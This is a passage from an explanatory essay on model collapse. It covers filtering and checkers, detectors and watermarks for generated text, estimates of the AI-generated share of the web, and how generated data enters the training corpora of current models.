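Human text dilutes a chain's errors. A developer can also try to remove them by filtering each batch of generated text before the next model trains on it. Any such filter changes an item's share in the same way:

share after filtering = share before × (acceptance rate for that item ÷ average acceptance rate)

In the example of the poet from Leeds, unchecked errors raise the share of false sentences to 63% after fifty generations. If a checker rejects half of the false sentences in every batch and none of the true ones, the false share levels off at about 2%. If it rejects only a tenth of the false sentences, their share levels off at about 18%.

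A checker helps because it supplies information the model lacks. A proof checker applies the rules of logic to every step, a test suite runs the generated code, and a human judge can look up a poet the text mentions.

### How accurate a checker must be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to compute eigenvalues, numbers that describe a matrix. With greedy decoding, its answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. With beam search, at least one of its 50 candidates was that close for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate it rated most probable was that close for only 19.2%, so the model could often produce a good answer without being able to identify it.

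Suppose a share p of a model's answers are wrong, and a checker accepts a share φ of the right answers and ψ of the wrong ones. Right answers outnumber wrong ones after filtering if (1 − p) × φ is greater than p × ψ, which means

p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% (no filter) | 50% |
| 90% | 30% | 75% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% |
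| 60% | 90% | 40% |

Feng and colleagues prove that, for simple yes-or-no classifiers with unlimited data, the next model goes from always right below this limit to always wrong above it, because it learns whichever label is in the majority.

The eigenvalue model tolerated more checking errors than the formula predicts. Without a checker, even 10 million generated examples produced a model worse than the one that generated them. A perfect checker nearly doubled the accuracy. The new model matched the model that generated its training examples when the checker accepted every right answer and about 54% of the wrong ones. For a model that is wrong 80% of the time, the formula puts that limit at only 25% of wrong answers. The gap is probably because wrong eigenvalues differ from one another, while a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer.

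The team also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise all of the articles. They kept the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the professional ones. A model trained on these scored higher than one trained on every professional summary. However, the test used the same word-overlap score as the filter, and the filter requires a human-written summary of every article.

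Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but training on the generated summaries that Llama 3 found most predictable worked about as well as training on a random selection. Training on Llama 2's own choices did improve on the original model. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 favoured articles that were easy to learn from, many of which were new to it.

### What a biased checker passes on

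A checker with a systematic bias passes that bias on. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied a chain of linear regression models with a checker that answers only yes or no. It accepts a generated example if the value lies within a set margin of the checker's own prediction. They prove that the models converge on the checker's own estimate, as long as the number of accepted examples keeps growing. Leaving out random noise, a simple version is

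estimate after k rounds = checker's value + (first estimate − checker's value) × ρᵏ

where ρ is between 0 and 1. Say the truth is 20, the first model's estimate is 30, the checker's value is 17, and ρ is 0.8. After six rounds the estimate is 20.4, which is almost right. After twenty it is 17.1. A developer who stopped after six rounds would conclude that the checker worked very well. In the theory, a stricter checker speeds up convergence but leads to the same final value.

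Yi and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. Their first image generator learned from only 500 real images. In each of 40 rounds, they kept the 10% of generated images that a checker rated most realistic. The final generator scored 21.2 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. The best checker had trained on those 60,000 images, so the generator learned from them indirectly. With weaker checkers, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

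Selecting the best 10% of examples of each digit separately prevented the digits that were easiest to generate from dominating. Within each digit, the checker still rejected the harder forms more often, which reduced variety.

In a test with a small language model, filtered news summaries improved for several rounds and then levelled off. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that performance on mathematical reasoning rose at first and then declined when each round used the same number of filtered examples. Runs that used more examples in each successive round maintained their performance better.

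### Selecting for correctness or novelty

A filter can also preserve patterns that a model would otherwise lose. Riis proves this in Theorem 2 for models that predict each word from a few preceding words but can also plan a few words ahead. For example, a model that uses only the last two words needs information from outside that window to close a bracket opened four words earlier.

If everything that models with a short context window generate is published and used to train later ones, the text can only settle into a state that such a model could have written without planning, so patterns that depend on longer memory disappear. If publication instead favors a quality that the short window can't supply, such as correctly closed brackets, the text can settle into a state that keeps some of these patterns. Favoring correctness or novelty can have this effect.

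Riis measured the difference in a 40-generation calculation with a five-word vocabulary. The divergence between the published text and what a short-window model would write fell almost to zero without selection and stayed above zero with it. The paper gives the divergence with selection as 2.57 bits in one place and 0.109 in another, so its size is unclear. The theorem covers only gradual rules, under which near misses keep some weight, not strict pass-or-fail filters.

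Selection has drawbacks even when it works. When Riis filtered text based on Conan Doyle's fiction to keep continuations that stayed within contexts familiar to the model, the text became more repetitive. Publishing only finished proofs and working code also leaves out the failed attempts, which he argues can help anyone learning to search for a proof or fix a program.

### When a filter removes the tail

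Many quality filters measure how closely a text resembles a reference. Suppose a filter counts the words a generated summary shares with a professional one that reads "Floods force hundreds from homes". "Rising water drives families out" is correct but shares no words with the reference, so it scores zero. "Floods force hundreds from schools" is wrong but shares four words out of five, so the filter would keep it and discard the correct summary.

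Even a mild preference of this kind compounds. If a filter accepts 90% of texts with a common wording and 60% of those with an unusual one, the odds of the unusual wording fall by a third in each generation. Under replacement, a wording that starts at 10% falls to 1.4% after five generations and 0.2% after ten. Sampling at a temperature of 0.9 reduces it by about as much over ten generations. A checker that tested only factual accuracy would not change the balance between the two wordings.

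Qiao and colleagues studied filters that compare generated samples with too narrow a reference, as when a hospital can check generated patient records only against those of its own patients. They proved that if every round keeps only the samples closest to a fixed target, variety eventually vanishes, even when all the original data stays in the training set.

If the data follow a bell curve and the filter keeps the half of each generated batch nearest the centre, the variance of that half is only 14% of the whole batch's. If each filtered batch is as large as the original dataset and is added to all the earlier data, the variance of the combined data falls to about 14% of its original value after ten rounds and 2% after a hundred. Without the filter, accumulating data this way would preserve nearly all the variance. Qiao and colleagues propose building a shared reference from several institutions'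 data without exchanging the raw records, which reduced the loss in their experiments.

A filter cannot restore a case that the model no longer generates, because it can only select from the text the model produces. A very rare case is almost as hard to recover, since a batch may contain no examples of it.

### Confidence as a guide

Some methods filter outputs by the model's own confidence instead of using an outside checker. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* proves that such a filter can prevent collapse under certain assumptions. But confidence may be an unreliable guide to quality, since in Feng's eigenvalue experiment the model's most probable candidate was no better than its ordinary answer. Confident outputs also tend to be common ones, so keeping them can shift the distribution further toward common cases.

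Another method does the reverse and ignores the tokens that the model predicts most confidently. Parker's *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (September 2026) reports that a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* used this method to let models tolerate more than 2.3 times as much generated data. The method and figure match those in *ForTIFAI* (2025), by Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues.

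During training, ForTIFAI's truncated cross-entropy rule skips any token to which the model already gives more than a set probability, which was 90% in the main tests. A fine-tuned model gives higher probabilities to its own text than to unseen text, so the rule should skip more generated tokens than human ones, without developers needing to know which text was generated.

The rule would not affect the drinks that follow "a cup of", because tea stays below 90% even after ten generations at a temperature of 0.9. If people use one wording 95% of the time and another 5%, the rule stops reinforcing the common one above 90%. A perfectly fitted model would then use the rare wording about 10% of the time, twice as often as people do, which is the same drawback that smoothing has.

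The figure of 2.3 comes from a test of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. In each of six rounds, Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues had the latest model regenerate all the earlier text, then added a new batch of human text. They tested how often the model ranked a true continuation of a passage from the first batch above a false one, and counted the rounds until its accuracy fell below 75%. With ordinary training, accuracy fell below that level between the first and second rounds, and with the new rule it took about three. The ratio depends on the cut-off, and the paper's conclusion gives a ratio of 1.7. The ratio measures how long the model lasted, not what proportion of generated text it could tolerate.

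The paper's other results are less impressive. On Wikipedia text, Llama's average over three tests fell from 65.9% to 59.4% with ordinary training and from 67.8% to 61.1% with the new rule. The new rule was about two points ahead before training on any generated text, and its score then fell just as much. Its lead in remembering facts did grow, from 0.8 to 2.2 points. These results support the rule more as a slightly better way to fine-tune these models than as a defence against collapse.

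### Detecting generated text

Developers could leave generated text out of the training data if they could identify it reliably. Drayson and colleagues trained a detector on writing by people and by 27 language models. It classified 94.8% of passages correctly when they were similar to its training data, but 86.1% when the subject areas were new and the generated passages came from GPT-4, which was not one of the 27 models.

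Suppose 100 passages in a corpus of 1,000 are generated and the rest are human-written, and a detector correctly classifies 86% of each kind. It flags 86 generated passages and 126 human-written ones. Deleting all the flagged passages cuts the generated share from 10% to 1.8%, but also removes 14% of the human-written text.

Drayson and colleagues resampled the corpus instead of deleting passages. They were more likely to draw passages that the detector scored as more human, and they could draw the same passage up to ten times. When the corpus had equal amounts of human and generated text, GPT-2's final perplexity under plain sampling was 26% lower with resampling than with training on the whole corpus. For SmolLM2 at a temperature of 0.9, it was 1.5% lower.

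Both models also did better than ones trained on the human text alone. Some of the gain may come from longer training, because the resampled corpus was 1.5 times as large as the original pool. Human text also made up at least a third of the pool in every test, which would slow the loss of rare cases even without a detector.

SynthSentry, a tool by Myakala and colleagues, scores whole batches of text by comparing them with a clean sample. It checks for a narrow vocabulary, a shortage of rare phrases, and unusually close agreement between three small language models' estimates of how predictable each document is.

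The first version was expected to wrongly flag 5% of clean batches, but it flagged 21% of the encyclopedic, legal and clinical ones. Setting the threshold from a separate set of clean documents brought the rate to 4–7% in every subject area. In a separate test, a randomly chosen generated document scored higher than a clean one 81–97% of the time, depending on which model wrote it. That test used only 12 documents of each kind, and most of the "human" text in the false-alarm test came from templates. None of the generated text came from a model trained on another model's output.

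SynthSentry can also delete the rare material that a developer wants to keep. In one trial, 70% of a small corpus was contaminated, and eight of the clean documents each stated a different invented fact. Removing the 75% of the corpus that SynthSentry scored highest deleted two or three of those eight documents, and the model trained on the rest recalled two fewer facts.

Watermarking makes generated text easier to detect by adding a hidden pattern as the model writes. In one common design, a secret key marks half of the vocabulary at each step, and the model chooses marked tokens slightly more often. Human text should contain about 100 marked tokens in every 200. A watermarked passage of that length might contain 130, and fewer than one in 50,000 human passages would contain at least that many by chance. Short passages are harder to classify, since about 13% of 20-token human passages would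 contain at least 13 marked tokens, the same proportion, by chance.

Xie and Hu list watermarks among the proposed ways to keep generated text out of training data, but Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues note that few developers have adopted them. Heavy editing can also weaken a watermark. A developer who finds a strong watermark can be fairly sure that a model wrote the passage, but a passage without one could have come from a person or from any model that doesn't add watermarks.

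## Whether the loop operates in the training of current models

The case that current models are exposed to the loop rests on four claims: models generate much of the new text on the web, that text reaches training corpora, it replaces human text, and nothing corrects it along the way. The evidence for the first two is strong. The third is true only in a limited sense. On the fourth, developers correct errors and odd habits when they notice them, but they are much less likely to notice that something rare has gone missing.

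### How much of the web is generated

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used a detector called Open Pangram to check 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 web snapshots in Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for training. In the July 2026 snapshot, the detector flagged 10% of all pages as written or substantially edited by AI, and 35% of pages published since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

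The second figure is less certain than the first. According to Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and those pages aren't a random selection. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of them presumably false alarms. Pew ran 62,370 pages through a commercial detector from the same company, and the two agreed on 96% of them, but because people wrote most of the pages, two detectors flagging pages at random would have agreed on about 90%. If both flagged the same number of pages, each passed more than a third of the pages that the other flagged.

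In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used Open Pangram and a second detector and got a much higher figure from the same archive. They sampled 5.1 million pages and estimated that 24% of those in the August 2026 snapshot contained text that a model had written or revised. The estimate for pages entirely in English was 33%.

Their estimate corrects for the detectors' errors. The simplest form of such a correction is

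true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Every flag on a page from before 2022 was counted as a false alarm. By that standard, Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. In one large test, it caught 72% of the fully generated English passages.

The correction explains only a little of the gap with Pew. With 10% of pages flagged, a 1% false alarm rate and a 72% detection rate, the formula gives about 13%. To reach 33%, Pew's test would have to miss more than 70% of generated pages. It may miss many, since Pew chose its own cut-off score. Visokay and colleagues also removed menus and other boilerplate before scoring, and excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. Neither study reconciles the two figures, so the safest estimate is that between 10% and 33% of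 English-language pages contain generated text.

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also reports 35%, but for English-language websites that were new in mid-2025. Pew's 35% covers everything dated since late 2022, including the early months when few people published generated text. Because the two figures measure different things, each is only weak support for the other.

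Visokay and colleagues estimate that the generated share of the web grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to January 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since. The share is 27.5% on the least-linked sites and 11.6% on the few hundred most-linked ones. It is 29.5% on .com addresses, compared with about 6% on .edu and .gov. A developer who favors well-linked or institutional sites will therefore collect less generated text than the average suggests.

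The estimate for pages with no English is 17%, but this is much less certain. Open Pangram caught only 36% of generated test passages in languages other than English, and the test included no French, Spanish or Japanese.

### How generated text reaches training

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an unusually clear case of accidental contamination. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add generated text. But some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek acknowledges that V3 may have learned from them indirectly.

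Developers add far more generated text deliberately. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model trained on 17 trillion tokens of web and generated text. Its developers generated more than 8 trillion tokens for its training, though the model may not have trained on all of them.

Generated text also passes from one developer to another. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a corpus of about 12.5 trillion tokens that includes every dataset in NVIDIA's public Nemotron pretraining collection. One family of those datasets, Nemotron-CC, contains web text rephrased by a model, according to *It's All Training* (2026). The newest material in Motif 3's corpus dates from March 2026, when generated pages were already common on the web.

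Developers train on generated text because it improves results, at least on average scores. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tested corpora in which a model had produced 10% to 90% of the tokens by rewriting existing documents, often in a teaching format. Every mixture beat the baseline score of 13.8, and the best, with 60–80% generated text, scored 16.8. The paper also concludes that original web text remains essential for common-sense reasoning and linguistic variety.

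*It's All Training* describes models of up to 13 billion parameters trained only on text that other models had generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and a few other sources. One with about 600 million parameters scored within five points of Qwen3-0.6B, a similar-sized model from Alibaba, on multiple-choice tests, despite training on far less text. It did much worse on tests that depend on broad knowledge of the web, which the team attributes to the limited set of sources. English Wikipedia alone has about seven million articles, so a corpus like this leaves out most of the tail before any model trains on it.

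When the team generated text by prompting a single large model with changing instructions, its questions had a narrow range of phrasings. They fixed this by training a separate model to vary its questions along six dimensions, including language, difficulty and the type of person asking.

Most of this is closer to one round of rewriting than to a chain of models. Each rewritten passage starts from an existing text, usually written by a person, so a rare fact in that text can reach the new corpus even though a model chooses the wording.

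### Whether generated text displaces human text

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues call the replacement regime highly unrealistic, because existing internet text remains available after a model is trained. Consistent with this, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens that builds on the data for V3.

Training data also includes older text, which lowers the share that is generated. Visokay and colleagues' estimates of the share of pages containing generated text average about 6% from January 2019 to August 2026, compared with 24% in the latest snapshot. The average is only a rough guide to a real corpus, because the same page can appear in many snapshots and developers remove duplicates.

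Mixing human-written text into each corpus limits how long the chains of models can get. If models trained on the previous corpus generate a share g of every corpus, the share of text that traces back through at least k models is gᵏ.

| Generated share of each corpus | At least 1 model | At least 2 | At least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6% | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| 24% | 24% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
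| 100% (replacement) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The most alarming experiments are all in the bottom row. Developers who generate half of their training text are in the third row, where a substantial minority of the text has been through several models.

Generated text displaces human text in one sense. If a developer's budget limits training to 17 trillion tokens, each generated token takes a place that a human-written one could have filled. The human text still exists, but the model trains on less of it. Web measurements can't show whether people are also writing less, because adding generated text raises its share even if people write as much as before.

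### What corrects it

Developers know about the risk and filter for it. DeepSeek removed mass-produced and templated pages from V4's web data, citing model collapse as the reason. Such a filter would probably still pass a single fluent article with a wrong date. DeepSeek also enlarged its multilingual corpus to capture more long-tail knowledge from different cultures, which addresses the loss of rare material more directly than filtering does.

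To look for signs that the web was getting worse, Dolezal and colleagues paid 50 people to check factual claims from each month's new sites. They found no significant link between the amount of generated text and the share of false claims. With 33 monthly samples, a correlation must exceed about 0.34 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

They did find that pages with generated text were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, and about twice as positive in tone. Both groups were still very diverse, with average similarities of 0.070 and 0.053 on a scale where 1 means identical. Writing style did not become significantly more uniform. So far the web shows some loss of variety but no measurable build-up of errors, which is roughly what we would expect after only a few rounds of the loop.

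### ChatGPT's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how ChatGPT increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors over several versions. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%.

The goblin mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but two thirds of the mentions. On average, a Nerdy response mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as other responses did. In 76% of the datasets it audited, OpenAI found that one of its training rewards, meant to encourage the Nerdy style, gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. The habit then spread to answers outside the Nerdy personality.

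OpenAI treats the reward as the root cause. It also describes reuse of model outputs as part of the mechanism:

1. The reward favors playful answers, some of which mention goblins.
2. The model writes more answers with goblins in them.
3. Some of those answers go into the data for fine-tuning.
4. Fine-tuning on them strengthens the habit.

OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". GPT-5.5 also used these words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. Reusing earlier models' answers would produce this result, but so could the reward, because GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI hasn't reported a comparison with a model trained without the reused answers, so outsiders can't tell how much reuse contributed.

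This was a short loop inside one company's training, and the text did not have to pass through the web. Its effect was also the opposite of losing rare cases, since a rare word became common because training rewarded it, much like a stock phrase that raters like.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. It could do this because users and employees had noticed the references to goblins and complained. People have nothing to notice or complain about when a model stops using a metaphor, so this kind of vigilance does little to protect rare cases.

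### Whether people now write more like models

New human text counteracts the loop only to the extent that it differs from what models write. Bestvater and colleagues counted some typical features of AI writing in pages published since ChatGPT's launch. Between early 2023 and early 2026, em dashes became about twice as frequent, and words such as "delve" and "tapestry" rose from 12 to 26 per 10,000 words. The construction "it's not just X, it's Y" became nearly three times as frequent.

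These pages include both human and generated text, so the trends don't show that people have changed how they write. If 35% of the pages are generated and people write the rest as they did before, the generated pages would need about 52 of the listed words per 10,000 words to account for the whole rise. That is a little over four times the early 2023 rate, which seems plausible for a chatbot.

The timing is harder to explain, because the listed words had already reached 26 per 10,000 by early 2024 and have hardly increased since, even though the share of generated pages kept growing. Newer models may use those words less, or the early 2023 figure may be unreliable, since few pages in those snapshots could have been published after the launch. To separate people's habits from models', researchers would need text that people certainly produced themselves, such as transcripts of unscripted speech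 or supervised essays.

The effect on the loop could be large if it is real. Suppose each new batch of text has a human share h, each model adds a bias δ, and human writers absorb a share c of the latest model's bias. The limit on bias that Taori and Hashimoto derived then becomes

total bias = δ / [h × (1 − c)]

With 20% human text and writers unaffected by the model, the total bias is 5δ. If writers absorb half of the model's bias, the total is 10δ, the same as with unaffected writers and only 10% human text.

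Such a change would also make detection less reliable. Visokay and colleagues measured the false alarm rate on pages from before 2022. Their statistical model allows that rate to change afterwards, but data from those pages can't establish how often a detector now flags someone who has picked up a chatbot's phrasing. Pages where a person supplied the facts and a model the wording are already hard to classify as human or machine writing. They may preserve rare facts better than rare turns of phrase.

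### Eight definitions and a forecast

Forecasts of model collapse disagree partly because researchers define the term differently. In *Position*, Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. They then predicted what would happen as developers train ever larger models on growing collections of real and generated data.

| What counts as collapse | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Average error rises catastrophically | No |
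| Average error rises at all | None given |
| Average error grows without limit | No |
| Variety shrinks toward zero | Far too slow to matter |
| Extra data helps less than it used to | Possible |
| Whole categories vanish or merge | Yes, to an unknown extent |
| The tail disappears | Partly, at an unknown speed |
| Models produce material unlike anything in the real data | None given |

Whether an experiment shows collapse can depend on the definition used. In the 2023 preprint by Shumailov and colleagues, OPT-125m's perplexity rose and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Schaeffer and colleagues say this is not collapse if the term means error that grows without limit or the loss of rare cases. The experiment does count as collapse if the term covers generating invented material, as the later models did.

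Their claim about variety comes from the same perfect copier that shows how finite samples lose rare items. For that copier, the time until only one item remains is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the original distribution. They conclude that, with something like a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. But the formula gives the time until total collapse, and the copier loses most of its rarest items long before then.

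The forecast depends on a judgment about which studies are most realistic, and the paper acknowledges that others may weigh them differently. Three of its four authors also worked on the studies that found accumulation to be safe. Still, the paper's main criticism seems right, since no major developer is known to discard all its earlier data.

The dispute over definitions has continued. Xu and colleagues argue for judging what will almost certainly happen to a single chain of models, because a developer trains only one and can't average over thousands. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (December 2025) found that the field still had no general definition. Xie and Hu are much more pessimistic than Schaeffer and colleagues, and write that recovery from collapse is nearly impossible. That holds for a chain cut off from its original data, but a developer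 who still has the data can return to it for training.

Language models kept improving through 2026, while the share of model-generated text on the web and in training corpora rose. This is strong evidence against late collapse, which would make models visibly worse at almost everything. It is only weak evidence about whether models are losing rare cases, because average scores can rise while rare material disappears. It also does not show how good the same models would have been with more human text.

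### The case for preserving human text

In *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues advise developers to keep access to the original human data and to keep collecting new text that models did not write. They also suggest that companies share the information needed to trace where text came from. Otherwise, they warn, it may become harder to train new models without web data from before chatbots were widespread. Their main concern is low-probability events, which often matter to marginalised groups and to understanding complex systems.

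Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the leading developers already hold large collections of older text, so setting it aside takes no extra work. This answers part of the concern, and public archives such as Common Crawl give newcomers some of the same material. The two positions are also more similar than they seem, because the original text keeps error bounded under accumulation.

An archive from 2021 contains nothing that people have learned or invented since. If a poet published a first book in 2025, every human account of it is in the part of the web where generated text is growing fastest. The poet's readers may have written only a few pages about it, probably on small sites that few others link to. To keep those pages, a developer has to crawl the sites with the most generated text and pick out the human writing with detectors that still make many mistakes. Records of where a text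 came from would help most in cases like this, and they are much easier to create at publication than to reconstruct years later.
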